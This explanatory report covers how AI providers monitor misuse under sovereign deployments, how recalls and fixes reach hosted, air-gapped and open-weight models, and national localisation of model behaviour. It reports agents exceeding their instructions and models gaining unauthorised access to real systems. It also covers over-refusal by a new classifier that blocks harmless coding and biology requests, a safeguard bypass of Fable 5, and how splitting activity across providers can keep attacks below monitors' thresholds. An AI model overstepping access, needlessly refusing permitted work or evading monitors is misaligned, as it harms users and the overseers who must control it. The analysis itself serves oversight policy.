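Both systems are now at least partly in use. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. The white paper OpenAI promised for September also exists, since by late November OpenAI was referring developers to its Appendix A. Anthropic's system works on its own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Customers without an exemption must still accept the 30-day rule for the most capable models. If they switch retention off, their requests return an error, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

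### How Private Safety Processing works

Convective's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, together with OpenAI's announcement, gives this sequence for customers with zero data retention:

1. A classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
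3. OpenAI keeps an index that shows where the record is, but no copy. If the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't open the record.
4. Automated software reads related records together and looks for a pattern.
5. If it finds one, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own logs, and can choose to show OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

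Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception. OpenAI keeps those for human review under every arrangement, because American law requires it to report them.

The first step limits what the fourth can find. If the classifier referred none of the twenty requests in the hospital case and the sampling rule kept one exchange in ten, the software would have about two of the requests to analyze, and the odds of an attack would be 4 to 100,000. OpenAI's classifier therefore has to refer exchanges at a much lower score than the score for blocking them.

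OpenAI's terms also let it withdraw zero data retention for a model from particular approved customers, after notifying them in writing. It then stores their text in encrypted form on its own systems, where staff can't read it unless the law requires them to. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may also read exchanges that a classifier has flagged.

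### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's design appears to start from a fuller record. The customer's prompts and the model's answers go into the customer's own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. After that, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Software then reads a rolling window of this traffic, looking for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details being used. Pogorelec adds that the software can catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

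When the software finds something, it writes a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer's security team collects the report and looks up the underlying exchanges in its own storage. Wells Fargo, one of the banks consulted, said it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Customers have to switch on their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately. Automated review matters to lawyers and banks because their rules often limit who may read a file. Eight members of a group representing large US banks helped to define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

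The two designs differ most in what happens after an alarm. OpenAI learns that a customer has triggered an alert, such as a severe cyber alert, and can suspend the account without the customer's agreement. Anthropic sends its flags to the customer, whose "people take it from there". Its announcement doesn't mention Anthropic getting a copy. If it doesn't get one, Anthropic has to rely on the customer to stop an attack, and can't learn from the attack unless the customer shares what it found.

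This also affects detection across customers, which was the main argument for having one provider watch one service. OpenAI could at least notice that five customers had severe cyber alerts in the same week, though it couldn't tell from the category alone whether the same people were behind them. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs Anthropic's safeguards, and all the data stays in the cloud company's own environment. An attacker who used one account on each cloud and one on Anthropic's own platform would split the evidence among three companies, even if no government had asked for a national copy.

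The same arrangement is useful to a government that wants a model hosted in its own country, because it shows that a provider can let another company run its detection software. A French or Emirati site operator could do the same job as Amazon if Anthropic trusted it with the software.

### What local storage already costs

Storing data locally can leave a provider with fewer records for monitoring misuse, even though the provider still runs the model. Under its terms for developers, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. It offers data residency in ten regions, but customers who choose any region except the United States must first get approval for a different retention arrangement. In eight of the other nine, from Australia to the UAE, the listed options are zero data retention and "modified abuse monitoring", which also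 keeps customers' text out of the logs except in rare cases involving images and files. Europe also offers two kinds of retention on OpenAI's own systems.

A government department in Canberra that stores its data in Australia therefore also loses the ordinary 30-day log, even if it wanted to keep it. OpenAI could technically keep the log on an Australian server, and Private Safety Processing could make up for much of the loss if the department adopts it. Even with Australian storage, OpenAI doesn't promise to run the model in Australia, because it makes that promise for no region outside the United States, Europe and the UAE. Account and usage data may leave the chosen region in every case.

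Customer-held storage provides only limited sovereignty. The storage services that Anthropic and OpenAI support belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a government worried about American jurisdiction still depends on its encryption keys for protection. Willing points out that a promise not to keep prompts doesn't determine where the rest of the data is stored or which country's law applies to it. The design partners Anthropic names are mostly large American companies. Anthropic also consulted public-sector customers, but doesn't identify a foreign government among them.

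Someone also has to check that the automated reader does only what the provider claims. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues for replacing promises with technical guarantees such as confidential computing and remote attestation. In remote attestation, a chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, so an outsider can confirm that it is the approved version. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because attackers constantly change their methods, but each new version of a classifier changes the signed record and someone has to approve it again.

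### Air-gapped Gemini

Both systems depend on the provider or its cloud partner running the model. The provider can then attach the check to every request and refuse service to a customer who turns off the storage. An on-premise model may still have a remote link to its provider, but an air-gapped one doesn't.

Google sells its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software that runs in the customer's own facilities. One version is air-gapped. Gemini's refusals are in its weights, so they remain when the model runs on the customer's machines. Classifiers that block single exchanges can also work without a connection if Google supplies them with the model, and so can software that compares exchanges within the site. Google can also limit use by contract, but it can't see whether the customer complies.

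Google receives none of the information that normally flows back to it, so it can't see prompts, answers, classifier scores or how often the model refuses. It also can't spot an unusual login that suggests a stolen password, or connect a user at the site with an account elsewhere. The customer is affected too, because its classifiers are only as current as the last update someone carried in.

One site that the provider can't monitor can be enough to hide an attack. Suppose one of the five accounts in the hospital case belongs to an employee at an air-gapped ministry, and the other four use a service that one provider monitors. The provider then sees sixteen requests instead of twenty. Its estimate of the probability of an attack falls from 91 to 40 percent, below the alarm threshold, and the ministry sees only its own four requests.

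But an air gap also prevents some of the misuse that monitoring is meant to catch. A criminal with a stolen password can't log in from abroad, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can't break into another country's health statistics. The remaining suspects are employees, visitors and the institution itself. A defence ministry may be better than Google at catching a dishonest employee, because it knows who was on shift, what each person was working on and who has access to which files. But if no one at the ministry reads the logs, no one is monitoring for misuse, because the air gap prevents the provider from doing so.

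A ministry could still give the provider some information about misuse without revealing its secrets. OpenAI's system shows that a provider can act on a category and a severity alone, and staff at an air-gapped site could manually export monthly counts by category and severity. These would arrive too late to stop an attack, but Google would learn that its refusals were failing. For a classified system, even the counts might reveal too much, since outsiders could infer from a rise in cyber alerts what the site is working on.

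### When the customer is the attacker

Anthropic's design works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose password has been stolen wants to know at once and will act. A company whose employee is misusing the model has nearly the same interest. But when the misuse is the customer's own policy, the flag goes to the people responsible for that policy.

For example, a state security service might use a model to break into journalists' phones. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the service would receive the report on its own operation. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would receive a category and a severity, and could cut the service off. But it couldn't read the exchanges, and the service could say it was testing its own country's defences. OpenAI would then have to accept that explanation, ask for evidence that the service could choose or withhold, or suspend a government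 client based only on a category and a severity. It could switch to the stricter form of retention, but its terms require it to warn the customer in writing first.

Some abuses by a state might not trigger an alarm. Anthropic's announcement names cyber weapons, biological weapons and stolen login details as signs of serious misuse. But suppose an interior ministry uses a model to sort intercepted messages by political opinion. A classifier would label this as ordinary office work, and the harm depends on whose messages they are and what happens to the people who wrote them. A provider's staff might recognise the abuse if they read full logs, but a signal that contains only a category won't reveal it.

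One remedy is to send the flags to someone other than the customer or the provider, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or a data protection authority. This would work with every form of control, including an air-gapped site if it admits an inspector. It needs a competent body independent of the ministry it watches, and the most repressive states lack one. A foreign inspector would be more independent, but few governments that wanted sovereignty would accept one.

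### How good the provider's monitoring is

Losing the provider's monitoring matters less if the provider wouldn't catch much anyway. The effect depends on the difference between what the provider would catch and what the customer catches instead. If a provider would detect 60 of every 100 attacks and a ministry detects 40, handing monitoring to the ministry lets 20 more through. If the provider would detect only 30, the ministry catches 10 more. Nobody has published such figures for a real provider and a real ministry.

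The best outside evidence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

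METR assessed how well Anthropic could detect misbehaviour by its models, not hacking by its customers. Anthropic could be poor at detecting model misbehaviour and still be good at detecting hackers, and its report on the operation against 50 organisations shows that it does find some sophisticated attackers. But Anthropic presents Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a defence against both, so doubts about how well it detects model misbehaviour are a reason to ask for evidence that it can detect hacking by customers.

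Records may also expire before the provider recognises an attack. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach. If the team took as long to recognise a similar attack by a customer, a record that expires after 30 days would already be gone.

Providers may well get better at monitoring. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and said that it planned to work with METR on an independent review. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems, among other things. Until such reviews produce detection rates, a government has no good way to tell how much protection it gives up when it takes over the logs. METR's reasoning suggests that this loss will grow. If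 the risk from misaligned models is low today mainly because their capabilities are limited, safety will depend more on monitoring as models improve, and an unmonitored copy of a later model will be more dangerous than one of a current model.

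## Who can correct or withdraw a model already in use

Detecting misuse protects people only if someone can then change the model or shut it off. Testers miss some faults before release, and attackers keep finding new ways past a model's refusals, so a provider needs to be able to fix or withdraw a model already in use. But a withdrawal takes the model away from everyone who relies on it, including hospitals and tax offices in other countries. A government that can order a withdrawal for safety can also order one to pressure an ally, and the ally may not be able to tell which reason is the real one.

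### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing. On 12 June, the US government sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

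CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown, so Americans could in principle have kept both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It switched both models off worldwide the same day and left its older ones running. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the directive as the first export control on specific AI models. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, it was also the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to an AI model.

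The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic tested the reported bypass and found that weaker models, including several of its own and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same results. It objected to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow flaw, and said the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

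Anthropic had an interest in calling the danger small, but an earlier dispute with the company also made the government's motives easy to question. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it wouldn't supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Publishing the reasons for the order would have helped outsiders judge whether it was about safety.

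Americans regained access first, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99 percent of cases. The system passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions.

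### What Anthropic agreed to

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions for lifting them. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if the company did not meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

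Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has started to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the method.

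These commitments should improve testing and incident reporting, but only for the US government. None of them entitles a foreign customer to a warning, an explanation or an appeal.

The administration was gentler with OpenAI. It asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI put off the full public launch until July. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." An executive order earlier in June had set up a voluntary framework in which developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. A delay before launch does less damage than a withdrawal because no hospital or ministry depends on the model yet, but foreign customers still have to wait for Washington's permission.

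### Reactions abroad

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The European Commission nevertheless signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while Fable was still offline. That week, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) listed obstacles to exporting American AI, including Washington's habit of deciding "on the fly" who may use advanced models.

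The clearest change of policy came from China, which by early July was considering export controls on its own models. Its Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as banning public release, according to CNAS (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the plan mirrored the American one, but that Beijing also worried about what its companies' models could do in a cyberattack. Beijing might therefore have acted even without the American example.

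The suspension's effect is harder to show elsewhere in Asia and in the Gulf. In September, South Korea chose a consortium to build a sovereign cybersecurity model, but its national model project was under way well before June. The UAE moved closer to the United States, which loosened its chip controls for the UAE in July. The suspension gave governments a better argument for plans that many of them already had.

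### How a fix reaches each kind of copy

The provider of a hosted service changes the model or its filters on its own servers, and every later request goes through the new version. Anthropic's shutdown took hours. The company's new classifier reached users of its own platforms on 1 July, and customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards. Providers sometimes keep an older version available for customers who need consistent behaviour, but they can retire it when they choose.

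An on-premise system with a remote link can receive an update almost as quickly, but the deployer usually decides when to install it. The deployer has good reasons to test the update first, and sometimes to refuse it. A ministry whose programmers use a model all day might well delay installing a filter like Fable's new one, which interrupts routine coding. Delaying would avoid the extra refusals but leave in place the flaw that the filter was meant to fix.

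At an air-gapped site, someone has to bring the update in and check it before use. If the site accepts updates every *T* days and needs *d* days to check each one, a fix that appears at a random moment takes on average

T/2 + d

days to come into use, and at most T + d. With updates every 90 days and two weeks of checks, both made-up figures, the average is 59 days and the maximum 104. An emergency delivery would be faster, but only if the provider can persuade the site that it needs one.

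With open weights, patching the model is up to the user. The industry analyst theCUBE Research considers this a strength for sovereignty, but notes that the user needs the staff to do it.

The durations in this table are rough estimates based on how each form works, not measurements.

| Form of control | How a fix arrives | How long the old version may last | What an order to cut off foreign users would do |
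|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Provider changes its own servers | Hours to days | End the service at once |
| Connected on-premise | Provider sends an update, deployer installs it | Days to months | Stop updates, and end use when any licence expires |
| Air-gapped | Someone carries in an update, deployer installs it | Weeks to months | Stop updates, and end use when any licence expires |
| Open weights | User downloads a new version | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Leave existing copies running, but possibly block later versions |

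A provider can build an expiry date into the licence for an on-premise or air-gapped model, so that the model stops working unless the provider renews it. If a ministry receives a fresh 90-day licence every 30 days, it will have between 60 and 90 days of use left whenever a cut-off begins, so a 19-day suspension like the one in June wouldn't have interrupted its service. But if the model turned out to be dangerous and the ministry refused to shut it off, it could keep running for up to 90 days. A longer licence gives the country more protection against a cut-off but leaves everyone else exposed to a faulty model for longer. The provider and the ministry could set the length according to what the model can do, using short licences for a model that is good at hacking and long ones for a model that sorts tax forms.

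### Open weights as a partial escape

A foreign government's order can't take an open-weight model away from a government that already has it. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues for such models, concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them. For the same reason, nobody can withdraw a faulty version.

A copy also falls behind as newer models come out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. A government that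 used Kimi and received no new open-weight model for a year after 3 December would then be using a model 458 days behind.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Laboratories may have reached the same level earlier with models they kept private.

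The lag also limits what recalling a closed model can achieve. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, which Washington had withdrawn from foreigners less than five months before Kimi's weights came out. The index measures general ability, so Kimi may still be worse at hacking. But withdrawing a closed model may delay the spread of similar abilities by only some months, which is useful mainly if defenders spend the time fixing their software.

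Open-weight developers have to make corrections before they publish. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until it published them, it could still change or withdraw the model. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had also measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the published version is still much better at hacking.

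### Who can withhold the next version

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Lawfare reports that they account for about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, up from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024. A country that relies on them depends on Beijing instead of Washington, at least for newer versions.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an online interface. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* suggests China may be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. But according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing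 also offers such models to developing countries as a "digital public good", under certain conditions.

If Beijing adopts the draft, foreign governments could keep using Chinese models as a hosted service but might lose the downloadable versions. That would have a safety advantage, because a Chinese provider could correct or withdraw a hosted model. But a government that wants a reserve model would lose the main attraction of Chinese models, which is that China can't switch off a downloaded copy as it can a hosted service.

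Chinese companies are still releasing open-weight models. On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Kimi's weights came out two weeks later. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had noted that open releases were continuing, although observers had been predicting a more closed Chinese industry since January 2025.

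A reserve model may also be less safe than the service it replaces. CNAS (2026) reports that in tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A ministry could add its own filters or choose Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months further behind. If it kept both a Chinese and an American model, it would lose access to newer versions only if Beijing and Washington both stopped releases.

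### What the June case supports

The June case shows that central recall is fast. Anthropic ended access to a model worldwide within hours and later gave every user the same fix. It could have done neither if users had been running air-gapped copies or open weights.

The case is much weaker evidence that the recall made anyone safer. If Anthropic is right that other available models could do the same things, attackers lost very little. The directive was also badly designed as a safety measure, because it barred harmless foreign users but would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone only because it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

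Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If providers build these controls, the US government could cut off foreigners next time without affecting American customers. It would then face less pressure at home to end the suspension quickly, but an order limited to foreigners would be less useful against misuse by Americans.

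Many governments will conclude that they need a copy nobody can switch off, even if it turns out to have a serious flaw. A licence or assured-access contract that guarantees a few months of use would meet much of that need and still let the provider withdraw the model eventually.

The case best supports central recall under a fair legal process. A law could require the government to give written reasons, apply a published test of severity and try a narrower measure before a shutdown. In June, for example, Anthropic might have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier, and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. Officials would still need a way to act within hours in an emergency, with a review afterwards. Lawfare argues that an export control could be justified for a model as good at hacking as Mythos if its guardrails failed, but warns that years of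 chip controls didn't keep China from narrowing the gap.

An American law wouldn't automatically give other countries a say. Affected foreign customers could see the reasons for an order to correct or withdraw a model, and challenge it, only if the law allowed this or their governments negotiated those rights separately. By mid-October the administration hadn't published the framework it now uses for new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

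## How far may a country's version of a model behave differently?

A government that dislikes how a model behaves can ask the provider for a version that behaves differently inside its borders, or fine-tune one itself, instead of demanding the model's withdrawal. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that only a few countries can develop frontier models and that the rest will have to adapt one. OpenAI calls this localisation, and it mostly affects one oversight task, setting the rules for how a model behaves. Most of the evidence about it comes from models that a provider hosts or tunes for a national customer.

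### What a behavioural specification does

A behavioural specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a model is meant to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), making this target public lets people tell whether an odd answer is a fault or is intended. For example, if someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and gets a series of ethical questions first, a reader of the Spec can see that this is a fault, because the Spec uses almost exactly this case as an example of a wrong answer.

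The Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI usually writes it up to three months ahead of what the models can do, and says they don't yet fully match it. The Spec covers only the models, not the separate filters, monitoring and account rules.

OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) uses five levels:

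- **Root** rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. Most are prohibitions, on behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, physically harm people or break the law.
- **System** rules also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user, for example for children.
- **Developer** instructions come from customers who build on the model.
- **User** instructions come from whoever is typing.
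- **Guidelines** are habits, such as not swearing, that the model drops when the context calls for it.

Objectivity is a user-level default, so a developer or user can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI requires this because it wants any change in factual stance to be visible and deliberate.

National versions can differ in four main ways, and OpenAI's published rules treat them differently.

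| What differs | Example | ChatGPT for consumers | Version for an organisation or government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and tone | Replies in Estonian | Allowed | Allowed |
| Omissions required by law | Material on a subject the law bans | Allowed, with a notice in the answer | Allowed, with no promise of a notice |
| Political framing | The state's account of a disputed border | Localisation may not change the substance or balance of facts | The customer can set a point of view by explicit instruction |
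| Limits on severe harm | Help with a biological weapon | Fixed | Fixed |

### OpenAI's localisation policy

The policy, published on 6 February 2026, has two parts. The first is a set of "red lines" for every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI won't let its models enable severe harms, including violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It also won't allow their use for manipulation, for targeted exclusion or for eroding people's participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

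The second part covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. For these products, OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information. It also promises that localisation won't override the Spec's binding rules, so a local version may change the language or tone but not the facts or their balance. If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must say in the answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. It must also mark anything added.

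These promises are not fully consistent. Leaving out one side of a dispute changes the balance of facts, even if the user is notified of the omission. The October 2025 Spec dealt with this by exempting "legal compliance" from the rule against overriding its principles. The notice is still very useful, since a user who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere, but it doesn't limit how much a law can require the model to leave out.

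### What a government's version may do

OpenAI's consumer promises do not apply when the customer is an organisation. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organisational ChatGPT accounts to follow them, "though we do not require it". It adds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience, but this is little help to a civil servant whose ministry allows only the official version.

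A ministry could instruct its version of the model to present the government's position on a border dispute as settled fact. The published rules appear to permit this, provided that the instruction is explicit and crosses no red line. The officials who use the system might never see the instruction. If OpenAI instead fine-tuned the model to present that position, there might be no instruction to find.

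The red lines still apply, but their wording leaves a lot to judgement. A model that gives every official the same one-sided history might count as manipulation, or only as an acceptable choice of style by a ministry. OpenAI decides, and the policy provides for no outside review or appeal. The company has at least put the Spec in the public domain, so a government that builds its own model could copy the red lines word for word.

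### The Estonian student app

OpenAI names only one localisation pilot in its policy, the one in Estonia. An education ministry official said in The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the country wanted a European chatbot for its schools and negotiated with Mistral, a French company, but Mistral's product wasn't ready. The national programme, AI Leap, instead built its student app on ChatGPT Edu. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes a joint effort by the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI.

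Most of the changes concern teaching. If a student asks for an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. It replies only in Estonian except in language lessons, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. Educational psychologists in Estonia wrote 19 criteria for how a good tutor behaves, and the programme continuously tests the app against them.

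Local knowledge also improved a safety feature. Students use the app partly as a diary, and one who describes a crisis needs the number 112 and the name of an Estonian youth service, not advice to call 911. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, told Thian that he is pressing the programme's partners for localised safety rules for under-18s. The Estonians noticed the problem because their own students were asking, though a provider in San Francisco would probably have addressed it eventually.

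A new Estonian law also classes the conversations as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent, even if the student has written something worrying. The app therefore has to recognise warning signs and suggest help by itself. The law gives students more privacy, but it also makes adults less likely to notice if the app handles a crisis badly.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Estonia asked for a political line, but it is worried about the values an outside provider might bring. In an assessment published by AI Leap, the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics listed 12 risks of the programme. One is "value drift", the risk that an app controlled by an outside provider may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The centre also warned that a domestic alternative might be lower in quality and less secure.

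That worry has some basis in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Edu to institutions, so the app appears to fall outside the consumer promises, including the promise about the balance of facts. Estonia has to rely on its contract, its own tests and European law. The 19 criteria measure tutoring, so they won't detect a political slant.

The app's results are modest so far. By March 2026, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 eligible students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. Users rated it 3.07 out of 5 in a survey with 182 responses, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report on AI in schools. The November report contained no learning results, but a randomised trial by the University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI should show whether students learn more. Even so, the programme is now expanding to vocational schools, according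 to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

### The version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a much harder case. OpenAI and G42 were building a ChatGPT for the UAE government, tuned to the local dialect and possibly with restrictions on content. An unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for government use, but the claim about the political line rests on that one source.

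The public would keep the global ChatGPT, adjusted to Emirati law, with a notice when the law blocks something. This matches the division in OpenAI's policy, under which the notices protect the public and OpenAI promises least for the category that includes the government's version.

The report will surprise few people who follow the UAE. After the Stargate UAE deal of May 2025, an unnamed political adviser predicted in Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* that OpenAI's model would be "fine-tuned to meet the requirements of the local government" and that existing limits on speech would apply to it too. OpenAI had presented the deal as a way to spread AI built on democratic values.

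It is unclear whether the government version has been finished. Four days after Albergotti's report, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with a G42 company, Inception, on back-office AI, starting with procurement and staffing. In November Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* describes one working pilot, in which AI helps officials check food imports against the rules. Officials make the final decision, and each assessment links to the regulation behind it. The article doesn't mention a version of ChatGPT tuned to the state's politics. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior official dates the partnership with OpenAI to early 2026, which fits the timing of the February report but doesn't show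 that the tuned version exists.

The food pilot suggests that a sensible test for government versions is whether people can check their output against a written rule. An importer can compare an assessment with the regulation and argue that the system got it wrong, but nobody can check an answer against a political line that the state hasn't written down.

The project is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own principles for national security partnerships, in which OpenAI argues that how governments use AI should be decided by accountable democratic institutions, "not by regimes unaccountable to their populations". The UAE does not hold elections that would make its government accountable in this sense, and G42's chairman is also the country's national security adviser. OpenAI, which interprets the red lines, also has a financial interest, because MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought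 OpenAI shares in October 2025.

### Rules written by states

China regulates the content of AI answers directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical requirements for what a model refuses. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of the sample that testers draw. They must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of the sample. The second requirement stops a developer from passing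 by making the model refuse anything about China.

The refusal bank covers political topics, such as subversion and damage to the country's image, as well as safety topics, such as terrorism and violence. If testers drew 300 questions, a model could answer 15 of them and still pass, and its score would be the same whether those 15 were about a banned newspaper or explosives.

The United States regulates the AI models its federal government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models bought by agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance partly by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results.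 In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write both principles into contracts.

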